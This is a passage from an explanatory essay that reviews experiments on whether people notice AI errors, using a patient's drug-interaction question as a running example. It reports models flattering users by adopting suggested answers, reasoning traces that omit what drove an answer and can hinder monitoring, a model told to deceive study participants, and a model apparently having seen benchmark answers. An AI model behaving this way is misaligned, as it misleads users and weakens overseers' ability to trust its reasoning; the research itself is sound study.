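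*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) separates the two. When researchers asked six models a question again, the answer changed for the worse in 10.3% of trials. When they first stated a wrong answer, without saying whose it was, this rose to 66.5%. When they stated a right answer, the models' answer changed for the better 63.1% of the time. The models therefore moved towards a suggested answer about equally often whether it was true or false, which makes them close to Goldman's non-discriminating reflector. If the patient writes "I read that these two are fine together, is that right?", a yes may be little more than a repetition of her own claim.

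Telling the model to start afresh doesn't fully remove the influence of the earlier conversation. In *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026), models gave a particular wrong answer 9.9% of the time when it hadn't come up earlier. That rose to 41.2% after a user had pressed for the answer, despite a final prompt meant to reset the conversation. Even a neutral mention of the answer raised the figure to 27.7%. The user should therefore repeat her question in a new conversation and leave out any answer she has in mind.

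### The model's stated reasoning

Many systems write out steps before they answer, and some show this reasoning trace to the user. A trace is faithful if its steps match the process that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) points out that researchers can't easily observe that process, so they look for behaviour that wouldn't occur if the trace were faithful.

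One method is to add a cue that should not affect the answer. Suppose the patient mentions that her cousin takes both drugs, and the chatbot says the combination is safe and gives a paragraph about enzymes as its reasoning. A researcher could ask again without mentioning the cousin. If the answer changes and the first trace did not mention the cousin, that trace left out something that helped decide the answer. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes a 2023 finding by Turpin and colleagues that models could pick up an answer from a superficial cue in the prompt and then rationalise it.

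In the same year, Lanham and colleagues tried another method. They cut models' written reasoning short or put mistakes into it, and found that the models could still reach the right answer. This suggests that the answers didn't always depend on the written steps. It could also mean that a model noticed the inserted mistake and recovered from it. Parcalabescu and Frank object more broadly that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another and don't reveal how it works inside.

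*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* tests for unfaithful reasoning without planted cues or tampering. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with different reasoning each time. The patient can try this herself by asking in one conversation whether it is safe to take the two drugs together and in another whether it is dangerous. If the chatbot says yes both times, at least one answer is wrong, however sensible the reasoning sounds.

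That study found that models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a similar result for three such models, including DeepSeek-R1, though it tested only one kind of hint on one set of questions. It also distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is roughly how well a reader can use the trace to keep watch on the model. A trace can seem faithful but be hard to monitor because it omits an important factor, and models differ widely in how often this happens.

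Traces can still expose problems, as GPT-5.2's did when OpenAI suspected that the model had seen benchmark answers. But recognizing that problem took engineers who knew what information the model should not have had. A novice can look for simpler slips, such as a dose copied incorrectly from her question, an arithmetic mistake or a conclusion that contradicts the steps before it. If she finds one, she has good reason to doubt the answer.

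Finding none should reassure her much less, because even a faithful trace can start from a false premise. A model that had wrongly learned that verapamil doesn't depend on CYP3A could state this premise and conclude from it that Paxlovid is safe to take with verapamil. The patient could follow every step and still need a pharmacist or a source she could trust to find out that the premise was false.

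## Experiments on whether people notice AI errors

Experimenters can count how many wrong AI answers people accept, because they choose questions with known answers and often control what the AI tells people. A patient at home can't keep this count for herself because she doesn't know which answers were wrong. Most experimenters have used puzzles and trivia, so their results apply only indirectly to advice about medicines.

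### How experimenters score reliance

Two figures describe how well someone judges an AI's answers: the share of right answers they accept and the share of wrong answers they accept. With perfect judgment, these would be 100% and 0%. If the shares are equal, the person isn't distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, whether they accept nearly all answers or very few.

Suppose an AI system answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A user accepts 90% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, which makes 72 right answers and 16 wrong ones. Of the 88 answers she accepts, 82% are right, compared with 80% if she had accepted them all. In general:

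share of accepted answers that are right = (p × a) / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here p is the AI's accuracy, a is the share of right answers she accepts, and b is the share of wrong ones she accepts. Her acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by a/b, a likelihood ratio like the one Goldman uses for a second expert. In this example a/b is only 1.125, so her acceptance barely raises those odds.

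Rejecting answers may even do harm. Eight of the 12 answers she rejected were right. If these were yes-or-no questions and she chose the opposite answer each time, she would get 76 questions right, four fewer than if she had accepted every answer. If she asked a pharmacist about those 12 instead, she would get 84 right. Asking about 12 answers chosen at random would get her to about 82.

Users who accept an AI's answer also may not have relied on it, since they might have reached the same answer without it. Researchers can account for this by recording people's answers before the AI replies, or by giving the same questions to a second group without the AI.

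### Puzzles with planted mistakes

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people say ten.

In the first experiment, 238 people could use a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 121 worked alone. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one at random, with a short explanation, so about half its answers were wrong. People consulted it on slightly more than half the puzzles, and followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. If people behaved the same way with a system that was right 80% of the time, 82% of the answers they accepted would be right, as in the invented example.

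The 79.8% exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. The comparison with people who worked alone is more informative:

| Condition | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot gave the right answer | 71.0% |
| Chatbot gave the wrong answer | 31.5% |

These figures include puzzles on which people had the chatbot but didn't open it. The chatbot's wrong answers lowered people's scores by about 14 percentage points, and its right answers raised them by about 25. On average, people with the chatbot therefore did slightly better than people without it, even though it was wrong half the time. But they were also more confident (77% compared with 65%), and those who happened to receive more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

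Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Across their three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 73.2% of the time. The researchers count all of these cases as surrender, which seems too broad, because some people may have read the explanation, thought about it and found it convincing. Participants had also probably used chatbots that were right much more than half the time, and the researchers had hidden the instructions that made this one fail. Shaw and Nave themselves say that deferring to a more accurate system can be the best choice.

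The experiments, which used seven puzzles, show that a confident wrong answer from an AI can mislead people on questions they could have worked out for themselves. Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents the findings to managers along with the researchers' claim that AI is now as influential in decision-making as intuition and deliberation, but experiments with seven puzzles can't establish that.

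In the third experiment, people noticed more of the chatbot's mistakes when they earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, 92.2% compared with 87.6%. If the chatbot were right 80% of the time, 86% of the answers they accepted would be right, compared with 81% in the control group.

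The experiment doesn't show whether the money or the feedback made the difference, because the same people received both. They also did better on a puzzle without the chatbot, with 64.2% correct answers compared with 42.4% in the control group, so some of them may have caught the chatbot's mistakes by working out the answer themselves. A patient couldn't check a chatbot's claim about how verapamil interacts with Paxlovid this way, because reasoning alone isn't enough to work out the answer.

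### Saying "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people admit they don't know an answer less often when an AI offers one. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*. They chose details that online text seldom mentions, so that the language model Step 3.5 Flash would almost always be wrong. In the last four of their five experiments, they showed people recorded wrong answers from that model.

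The table gives the share of questions on which people said they didn't know, left a blank or typed something meaningless, when no money was at stake.

| Experiment | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live model | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: recorded answers | 44% | 3% |
| 2: people also rated their confidence | 17% | 1% |
| 3: no confidence ratings | 32% | 2% |
| 4: AI answer appeared automatically | 35% | 1% |

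All five figures fell, with the largest drop from 44% to 3%. Experiment 4 is perhaps the closest to everyday searching, since many search engines now automatically put an AI summary above the results.

The harm here came from the wrong answers, not from the fall in "I don't know" responses, which a good reference book would also cause. In the second experiment, people without AI got 28% of the questions right and 55% wrong, and declined the rest. With AI, they got 10% right and 89% wrong, and their average confidence was 76 out of 100, compared with 30 without it.

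Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on the advice can't have been sensible delegation, because the advice was wrong. But the participants didn't know it was wrong. Copying the answer is reasonable for someone who can't remember the turtle and believes that chatbots are usually right about films. The experiments show how readily people accept an AI's answer, but not how often this misleads them in ordinary use. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on one question but were often right on the other five.

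Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether the fall would be as large with an AI that is usually right. If people can't tell when an AI is usually right, the fall should be just as large, but it would do much less harm. The drop in right answers is harder to excuse, because some people with AI must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. The advice therefore did more than fill gaps in their memory.

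Small payments changed this only a little. In the second experiment, some participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Under these rules, answering pays on average if the chance of being right is above 50%. People with AI reported about 74% confidence, so answering made sense by their own estimate, but that estimate was too high. In the third experiment, when the researchers reminded people of the payments before every question, those with AI declined 8% of questions instead of 2%. They also consulted the AI less often and got 16% right instead of 11%.

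### Learning from an assistant's mistakes

People who use a chatbot repeatedly might learn how reliable it is. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Students answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for a particular answer and allowed to lie. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

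In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the assistant that had always been right persuaded 95% of its group, the one that had been right half the time persuaded 80%, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 61%. The researchers expected about 40% to switch by chance, because the fifth question was one the student had been unsure about. The students learned something from the feedback, but much less than they could have. With two possible answers, an assistant that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because the user can choose the other answer.

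The students did notice the mistakes. They rated how often the assistant had said something incorrect on a scale of 1 to 7, and the average was 5.6 in the group whose assistant was always wrong and 3.0 in the group whose assistant was always right. Many students in the first group therefore seem to have been sceptical of the assistant in general but still accepted its next answer. They also thought it about equally likely that the assistant had made errors and that it had been instructed to mislead them.

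Students also could not judge the assistant by its arguments. On the fifth question, it persuaded 82% of them when it was wrong and 76% when it was right, a difference that could easily be chance. Their accuracy on that question went from 51% before the conversation to 47% after it. Across all four experiments, Jones and colleagues found that true claims were more persuasive than false ones only when people had been very confident of their own answer.

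Without feedback, people didn't learn which assistants to trust. Jones and colleagues report that when people received feedback, helpful assistants persuaded them 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21%. Without feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%. These rates are lower than in the first experiment, probably because people in this later one had been confident of their answer to the final question. In another experiment with feedback, people accepted an AI's advice 83% of the time and a human adviser's 65%.

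GPT-4.5 was instructed to deceive people in many of these conversations, as ordinary chatbots seldom are, so its arguments for false answers may have been harder to resist than an honest mistake. But ordinary users get much less feedback than these students did. Jones and colleagues point out that real outcomes often arrive late and have several possible causes. If a patient with COVID-19 takes both her drugs and feels faint the next morning, she may blame the infection. If she feels fine, she may conclude that the chatbot was right when she was only lucky.

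### Predicting failures on other questions

Even a user who gets good feedback has to decide what it implies about her next question. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how people decide this. It uses an example from mathematics to explain why a more capable model can serve people worse. One model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who tries the first model will probably use it only for arithmetic and get right answers every time. If she sees the second model do multivariable calculus, she may trust it with all three subjects, and a third of its answers will be wrong if she uses it equally for each.

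To find out what people expect, the researchers collected nearly 19,000 judgments on questions from two large benchmarks. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates. Wrong answers led them to change their estimates more often than right ones did, and failure on an easy question lowered their estimates for a hard one more than success on an easy question raised them.

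This reasoning works well with human experts, but it misled people about Llama 2, a model from Meta. After seeing Llama 2 solve a problem about income and saving, people became more confident that it could answer a basic arithmetic question, which it got wrong. It also kept track of the players in one puzzle about a soccer team but failed on another with almost the same wording.

Vafa and colleagues then compared people's expectations with eight models' results. They didn't have judgments for every pair of questions, so they trained a small language model to estimate them. GPT-4 matched the estimated expectations best when right and wrong answers counted equally, but worst when a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

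The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Under the heavier weighting, the eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because wrong answers count for so much, a model's score is close to the average chance of error people would have given it on the questions it got wrong. That was roughly 38% for GPT-4 and only about one percentage point higher for Alpaca, a much weaker model. On average, people would have thought a right answer more likely than not from either model on these questions.

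All eight models are now old, and current ones would probably pass the arithmetic test. People may also have learned more about where AI systems fail. But models still get some questions wrong that people consider easier than ones the models get right. A user who sees a model answer one question correctly can therefore still be wrong to trust it on another, though probably on different questions from those Llama 2 got wrong.

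### Hedges, confidence labels and refusals

Users wouldn't have to predict failures if a chatbot marked its doubtful answers in a way they understood. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 80 of them right. It states 70 plainly, of which 66 are right, and introduces the other 30 with "I'm not certain, but", of which 14 are right. A user who checked only the 30 hedged answers with a pharmacist would catch 16 of the 20 errors, but a user who took the phrase for politeness and ignored it would catch none.

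In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of reliability labels for chatbots, all participants thought it important to know how confident a chatbot was. But they understood "confidence" in many different ways, and several changed their interpretation during the interview. One said they would want the confidence figure to be 100% for a question about their health. Participants also reacted strongly to the idea of a confidence label turning out to be wrong, and one said they would probably stop using AI if that happened.

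The ambiguity matters because a confidence label of 80% might mean that 80% of similar answers are right, or that the model gave the same answer in 80% of its attempts. Ding's experiment with GPT-4.1 shows how much these can differ. A single reply also contains many subclaims, and the patient couldn't tell from one label for the whole reply whether the doubtful part is the drug's manufacturer or the danger of taking it with verapamil. Many participants said that a confidence label wouldn't be enough by itself. Interviews also can't show whether people with such a label would accept fewer wrong answers.

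A chatbot can also express doubt by declining to answer. The more cautious model in the earlier 100-question example declined the questions it would probably have gotten wrong. When a chatbot does this, a user who has seen it decline several questions has good reason to trust its answers more.

People don't seem to draw this inference. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) compared systems that sometimes refused with others, and asked people how confident they thought the AI was. Participants rated a system's definite answers as no more confident when it had refused other questions. Adding explanations to the refusals didn't reliably change how confident the refusals seemed. These ratings measured how confident the AI seemed, so people might still have thought its answers were more accurate. But if they didn't, teaching a chatbot to decline doubtful questions would make it more reliable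 without making users trust its remaining answers more.

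## Experiments with sources, explanations and second opinions

Developers can add a checking button, links to sources, an explanation or another system's opinion to a chatbot's answer. Researchers have tested each of these by including it for some people or answers but not others. The most useful experiments measure both how many right answers and how many wrong answers people accept.

### Buttons for checking an answer

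Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, told 477 people that they were helping test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and got back false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. One version of the assistant made small talk and typed its answers out gradually, according to Digital Trends. People who got this version found the false information more credible than people who got a more mechanical one did.

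The researchers also varied how people could check the answer. Some had no way to check it, and some saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button that looked for evidence behind the answer. Some of them had to click it to continue, while the rest could choose whether to click. In the university's account of the study, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, McVerry (2026) reports that trust fell only among people who clicked the button. Nearly half of those who had the choice clicked it.

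The study can't show whether checking also lowers trust in true answers, because everyone received false ones. A good checking tool would always have shown this assistant to be wrong. People might have trusted a true answer more after checking it, or checking might have made them suspicious of everything. Those who chose to click may also have had more doubts to begin with, so the people randomly assigned to the group that had to click are a better test of the button.

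If half of users click a button for checking answers, it can expose at most half of the errors, unless they click more often when the answer is wrong. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested whether people check wrong answers more often. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer, and made three of the answers wrong. Participants could use any website, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened. Eighty-two people opened at least one page other than an AI tool for every question, and 63 never opened one. There was no detectable difference in how often participants checked right and wrong answers. The decision to check depended mostly on the person, and people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere.

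Opening more of these pages was not associated with more right answers either. This may be partly because the researchers picked questions on which search results were misleading. One question asked which country has the most forest per person. The chatbot wrongly answered French Guiana, which is part of France. The right answer at the time was Suriname. Someone who found French Guiana at the top of a list could easily think she had confirmed the chatbot's answer. Yazan and colleagues also cite five experiments in which searching online made people more likely to rate false news articles as true.

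People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were much more likely to reject its answer, but the effect was almost as strong when the answer was right as when it was wrong.

### Links to sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured how sources affect whether people accept right and wrong answers. They asked 308 people difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional AI system called Theta answered each question and was right half the time. Some of its answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither.

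| Theta's answer came with | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When there was no explanation, adding sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. The rise by itself could be chance, but sources are unlikely to have affected right and wrong answers equally. The researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, which is probably why people who saw only the answer accepted more wrong answers than right ones. The differences between rows are therefore more informative than the percentages themselves.

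The best format depends on how accurate the system is. With Theta, people got the most questions right when they had sources alone (52.6%, compared with 51.5% when they had both sources and an explanation). If people accepted the same shares of right and wrong answers from a system that was right 80% of the time, they would get 68.5% right with both and 65.1% with sources alone. On that assumption, adding an explanation to the sources would help once the system was right more than about 57% of the time. With the 80% system, accepting every answer would do better still, at 80%, because people rejected so many right answers on these questions.

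Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one on all four questions that came with links. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source reached the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but opened none. Even after opening a source, people usually kept the wrong answer, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Audits of citations have found that the links in ordinary AI answers are often worse. The people who opened sources may have been more careful in general, so the difference of 13 percentage points may overstate the effect of reading a source.

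Links can persuade people who don't open them. Several participants said the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had gone against Theta when it gave none. Answers with more citations also tended to win in *Search Arena*, for which Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) gathered about 12,000 votes from users comparing answers by two unnamed AI systems with web search. For about 800 conversations, the researchers also used an AI system to compare the claims with the pages they cited. In their statistical model, the coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported the claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. In either case, an answer one unit ahead on the study's normalised scale, and otherwise equal, would win about 57% of the votes.

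This is only a correlation, and answers with many citations may be better in other ways. People may also vote for an answer they wouldn't act on. But the voters don't seem to have distinguished relevant citations from irrelevant ones. If the patient with the verapamil gets one reply with eight links and another with two, the extra links give her little reason to prefer the first reply until she has opened some of them.

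### Explanations and reasoning traces

Explanations made people in the Theta experiment more likely to accept answers, whether right or wrong. Without sources, an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong ones by about 5. Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When Theta was right and gave no sources, 71% said they were likely to ask one after seeing only the answer, compared with 28% after also seeing an explanation.

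Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, one of Theta's responses included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with such contradictions, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. So contradictions helped people reject wrong answers, although with only three such questions, some of the difference may come from the questions themselves. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether people would also reject a right answer because of a harmless slip in its explanation.

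A small earlier study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, with 16 people in each condition, had already found a similar weakness in explanations. Yazan and colleagues report that people in that study who had a chatbot's help checked claims faster than people who read Wikipedia passages, and about as accurately, but did worse when ChatGPT explained a wrong verdict.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether seeing a model's reasoning trace helps people judge its answers. The participants were high-school graduates, with 25 in each group. Each saw eight problems from a hard Indian entrance exam in mathematics, physics and chemistry, along with DeepSeek-R1's answers, half of which were correct. Participants earned 25 cents each time they judged correctly whether an answer was right. Few of them knew how to solve the problems,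 which puts them in roughly the same position as the patient, though they had studied the basics of these subjects.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

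In the table, people who saw a trace accepted right answers 15 points more often than people who saw only the answer, and they accepted wrong answers equally often. This doesn't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that traces make people accept more answers whether or not they are right. Palod and colleagues also conclude that only two-sided arguments improve people's judgment, but people with traces and people with two-sided arguments both judged 60.4% of the answers correctly. Each group judged only about 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, so a seven-point difference, such as the apparent benefit of two-sided arguments on wrong answers, could easily be chance. The 15-point rise with traces is less likely to be chance.

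Most users of commercial chatbots don't see a full trace, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seems to be a summary. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) calls what users see a "reasoning representation" to distinguish it from the trace. In the exam experiment, the summary seemed to help less than the full trace, but the groups were too small to be sure.

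Participants were also poor judges of which explanations helped them. They said that 83% of the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of the traces. Yet a different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written those arguments after DeepSeek-R1 had produced the answers. Participants accepted 87% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful. But they judged fewer answers correctly when they found the trace helpful (56%, compared with 67%). Kim and colleagues saw a related confusion in a preliminary study, in which nine of 16 ChatGPT users took its explanations as at least a partial account of how it had reached its answers.

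It would take the patient almost no effort to ask her chatbot for the best case against its own answer. The reply might mention the enzyme CYP3A, which she could ask a pharmacist about. A chatbot can also argue plausibly against a right answer, but in this small experiment people rejected no more right answers with two-sided arguments than with no explanation.

### When checking costs less than solving

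Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2024), which Palod and colleagues draw on, offers a reason why explanations so often disappoint. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a person's decisions only if it helps her verify the answer, which is worth doing only if it takes less effort than working the answer out. A sudoku is an ideal case, because it might take half an hour to solve, but anyone can check in a minute or two that no row, column or box repeats a number. Theta's population figures were also easy to check, because comparing 213 million with 430 million takes seconds.

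The patient's decision whether to check an answer can be put as a rough rule. Checking is worth the trouble if:

chance the answer is wrong × chance the check reveals it × harm avoided > cost of checking

Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that the reply about verapamil is wrong. If it is wrong, a call to the pharmacist would reveal the mistake 70% of the time, and she would pay $100 to avoid the harm. The call is then worth up to $14 of her time and trouble. If a fluent explanation persuades her that the chance of a mistake is only 5%, the call seems worth just $3.50, even though the answer is no more likely to be right. An explanation can therefore help by making a check easier or more likely to find a mistake, but it can do harm by making the check seem unnecessary. The drop in follow-up questions in the Theta experiment fits this account. People also opened sources slightly less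 often when they had an explanation, though that difference could be due to chance.

The same rule may explain why so few participants clicked. People who opened a source spent about a minute longer on the question and gave the right answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% for those who didn't. If clicking caused the whole difference, each additional right answer took about nine extra minutes. Participants received a flat $3.75 for the study, so they had little reason to spend that time on trivia. Low click rates in such experiments may reflect the pay as much as carelessness, and someone deciding whether to take two drugs together has far more at stake.

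Some easy checks, such as confirming that a cited article exists, seldom reveal the mistake. A link to the exact sentence in the FDA's fact sheet would help the patient more than a link to the whole document. A full reasoning trace may take her longer to follow than an expert would need to solve the problem.

The exam experiment fits this account less well. Most participants could not verify the answers, yet traces and two-sided arguments seemed to improve their judgments a little. They may have recognised an occasional bad step without being able to solve the whole problem. The gain was also small enough that chance could explain part of it.

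### Several AI answers

Asking another AI is one of the easiest checks. In the experiment that tracked people's browsing, those who consulted more AI tools gave more right answers overall. Yazan and colleagues found a significant association when the original chatbot was right, but not when it was wrong. Consulting another AI therefore seems to have reassured people about right answers more than it helped them catch wrong ones, though people who did so may have differed from the others in other ways.

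Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, randomly assigned people to see advice from one, three or five AI advisers. Each of the 260 participants in their main study made 50 predictions of one kind: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. For each prediction, participants gave their own answer, read the advice and then answered again. The advisers were simple programs called decision trees, each right on 70% of the cases, and GPT-4o put their reasons into words.

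People were slightly more accurate with three advisers than with one on two of the three tasks. On income, for example, their accuracy was 73.7% with three and 70.6% with one. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task. The next table shows how often, on average, people with three advisers switched to the majority's answer when most of the advisers disagreed with their first answer.

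| Task | Majority right: all three agreed | Majority right: two to one | Majority wrong: all three agreed | Majority wrong: two to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 79% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 58% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 68% | 35% |

People switched far more often when the advisers were unanimous, whether or not the advice was right. On the income task, they gave up their own right answer 79% of the time when all three advisers agreed on the wrong one, but only 40% of the time when one adviser agreed with them. They also switched to right advice about half as often when one adviser dissented. Whether the panel was unanimous or split, they switched to wrong advice roughly as often as to right advice. Following a unanimous panel can still be sensible if such panels are usually right, and Tsuchiya and Baba report that unanimous panels of five were highly accurate.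 When five advisers split three to two, reading their advice did not significantly improve people's accuracy on any task.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found a similar pattern in teams that answered questions with help from several AIs. The teams changed their answers more readily when the AIs agreed, and were right more often. When the AIs disagreed, the teams turned down more good advice.

Agreement was a useful sign in those cases, but *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested what people do when it isn't. The experiment broke an AI's advice down by the kinds of input behind it, and the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether those parts agreed or conflicted. Participants still took agreement as a reason to follow the AI, which is understandable, since agreement is usually some evidence of accuracy.

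People follow other people in much the same way. In Solomon Asch's experiments, which Tsuchiya and Baba recount, people went along with a unanimous group's plainly wrong answer in 37% of trials on average. Some participants with AI advisers described similar pressure, while others said they had treated the advice as a vote. If the advisers bring separate evidence, someone guessing a stranger's income has much better reason to defer than Asch's participants, who could see the right answer for themselves.

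The researchers presented the decision trees as different advisers, but all of them had learned from samples of the same 500 cases, so together they provided less evidence than the same number of independent advisers would have. Different chatbots similarly learn from overlapping text.

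## Experiments on subject knowledge and AI literacy

Checking tools give every user the same help, but users differ in what they already know. Some know the subject of the question, as a pharmacist knows how the body clears verapamil. Others have what researchers call AI literacy, which is knowledge of how AI systems work and fail. The patient can't learn pharmacology tonight, but a short lesson on AI might help her with questions on any subject.

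Researchers usually infer subject knowledge from people's profession or years of experience. They measure AI literacy with a multiple-choice test or by asking people to rate themselves. Self-ratings are weaker evidence, because people who overrate themselves seem more literate than they are. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), which tested an AI literacy workshop, found that students' self-ratings did not predict how they managed their use of a language model in a science task or how well they did on it.

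### Experts given wrong advice

In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who have less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, and two of the eight suggestions were wrong. Human experts wrote all eight, but some participants saw them labelled as advice from an AI system.

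About 28% of the radiologists rejected both wrong suggestions, compared with 17% of the other doctors. Another 28% of the radiologists got the diagnosis wrong both times, compared with 42% of the others. Radiologists were therefore right about half the time on the X-rays with wrong advice, and the other doctors about 38% of the time. With correct advice, accuracy was 40 percentage points higher for radiologists and 38 points higher for the others. Radiologists were more accurate overall, but wrong advice seems to have lowered their accuracy just as much.

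Radiologists also rated the advice as lower in quality when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but the label did not significantly affect their diagnoses.

The experiment by Gaube and colleagues can't identify a gullible type of doctor, because each doctor saw only two wrong suggestions. They call the doctors who missed both "susceptible", but if every radiologist had an even chance of catching each error, a quarter of them would miss both by luck alone.

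Experience made a clearer difference in a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to give them a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the AI was right | Rated correctly when the AI was wrong |
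|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI was right, the three groups of radiologists were about equally accurate. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced ones, but still got over half of the cases wrong.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that experience gave stronger protection against AI errors. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI, which sometimes marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. On the scans with these false marks, inexperienced readers called 63% normal without AI but only 23% with it, while very experienced readers called 63% normal both times. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, so the lack of any change among the most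 experienced readers may be partly luck.

Computer assistance can make even the best readers of mammograms worse. *Analyzing Barriers and Enablers for the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* describes an analysis by Povyakalo and colleagues in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without older detection software. The software helped the 44 weaker readers find 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers, but the six best readers found 14.5 points fewer of the difficult ones when they used it. With only six readers, that second estimate is imprecise, and the plausible range is 3 to 26 points.

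Doctors may also follow an AI's wrong estimate even when they have judged the case correctly themselves. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents read breast images alongside wrong risk estimates from a language model. In 19.4% of the cases they classified correctly, they still changed their plan for the patient to fit the AI's estimate.

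### Members of the public with medical questions

People without medical training probably miss more of an AI's medical errors than specialists do. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 answer 150 patient questions that doctors had already answered on a website. Four doctors graded GPT-3's answers for accuracy. In one experiment, 96 people then rated a mixture of AI and doctors' answers without knowing who had written them. They judged 95% of the accurate AI answers valid, compared with 87% of the inaccurate AI answers and 81% of the doctors' answers.

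These people's approval is very weak evidence that an answer is right. If they accepted the same shares of answers from a system that was right 80% of the time, 81% of the accepted answers would be right.

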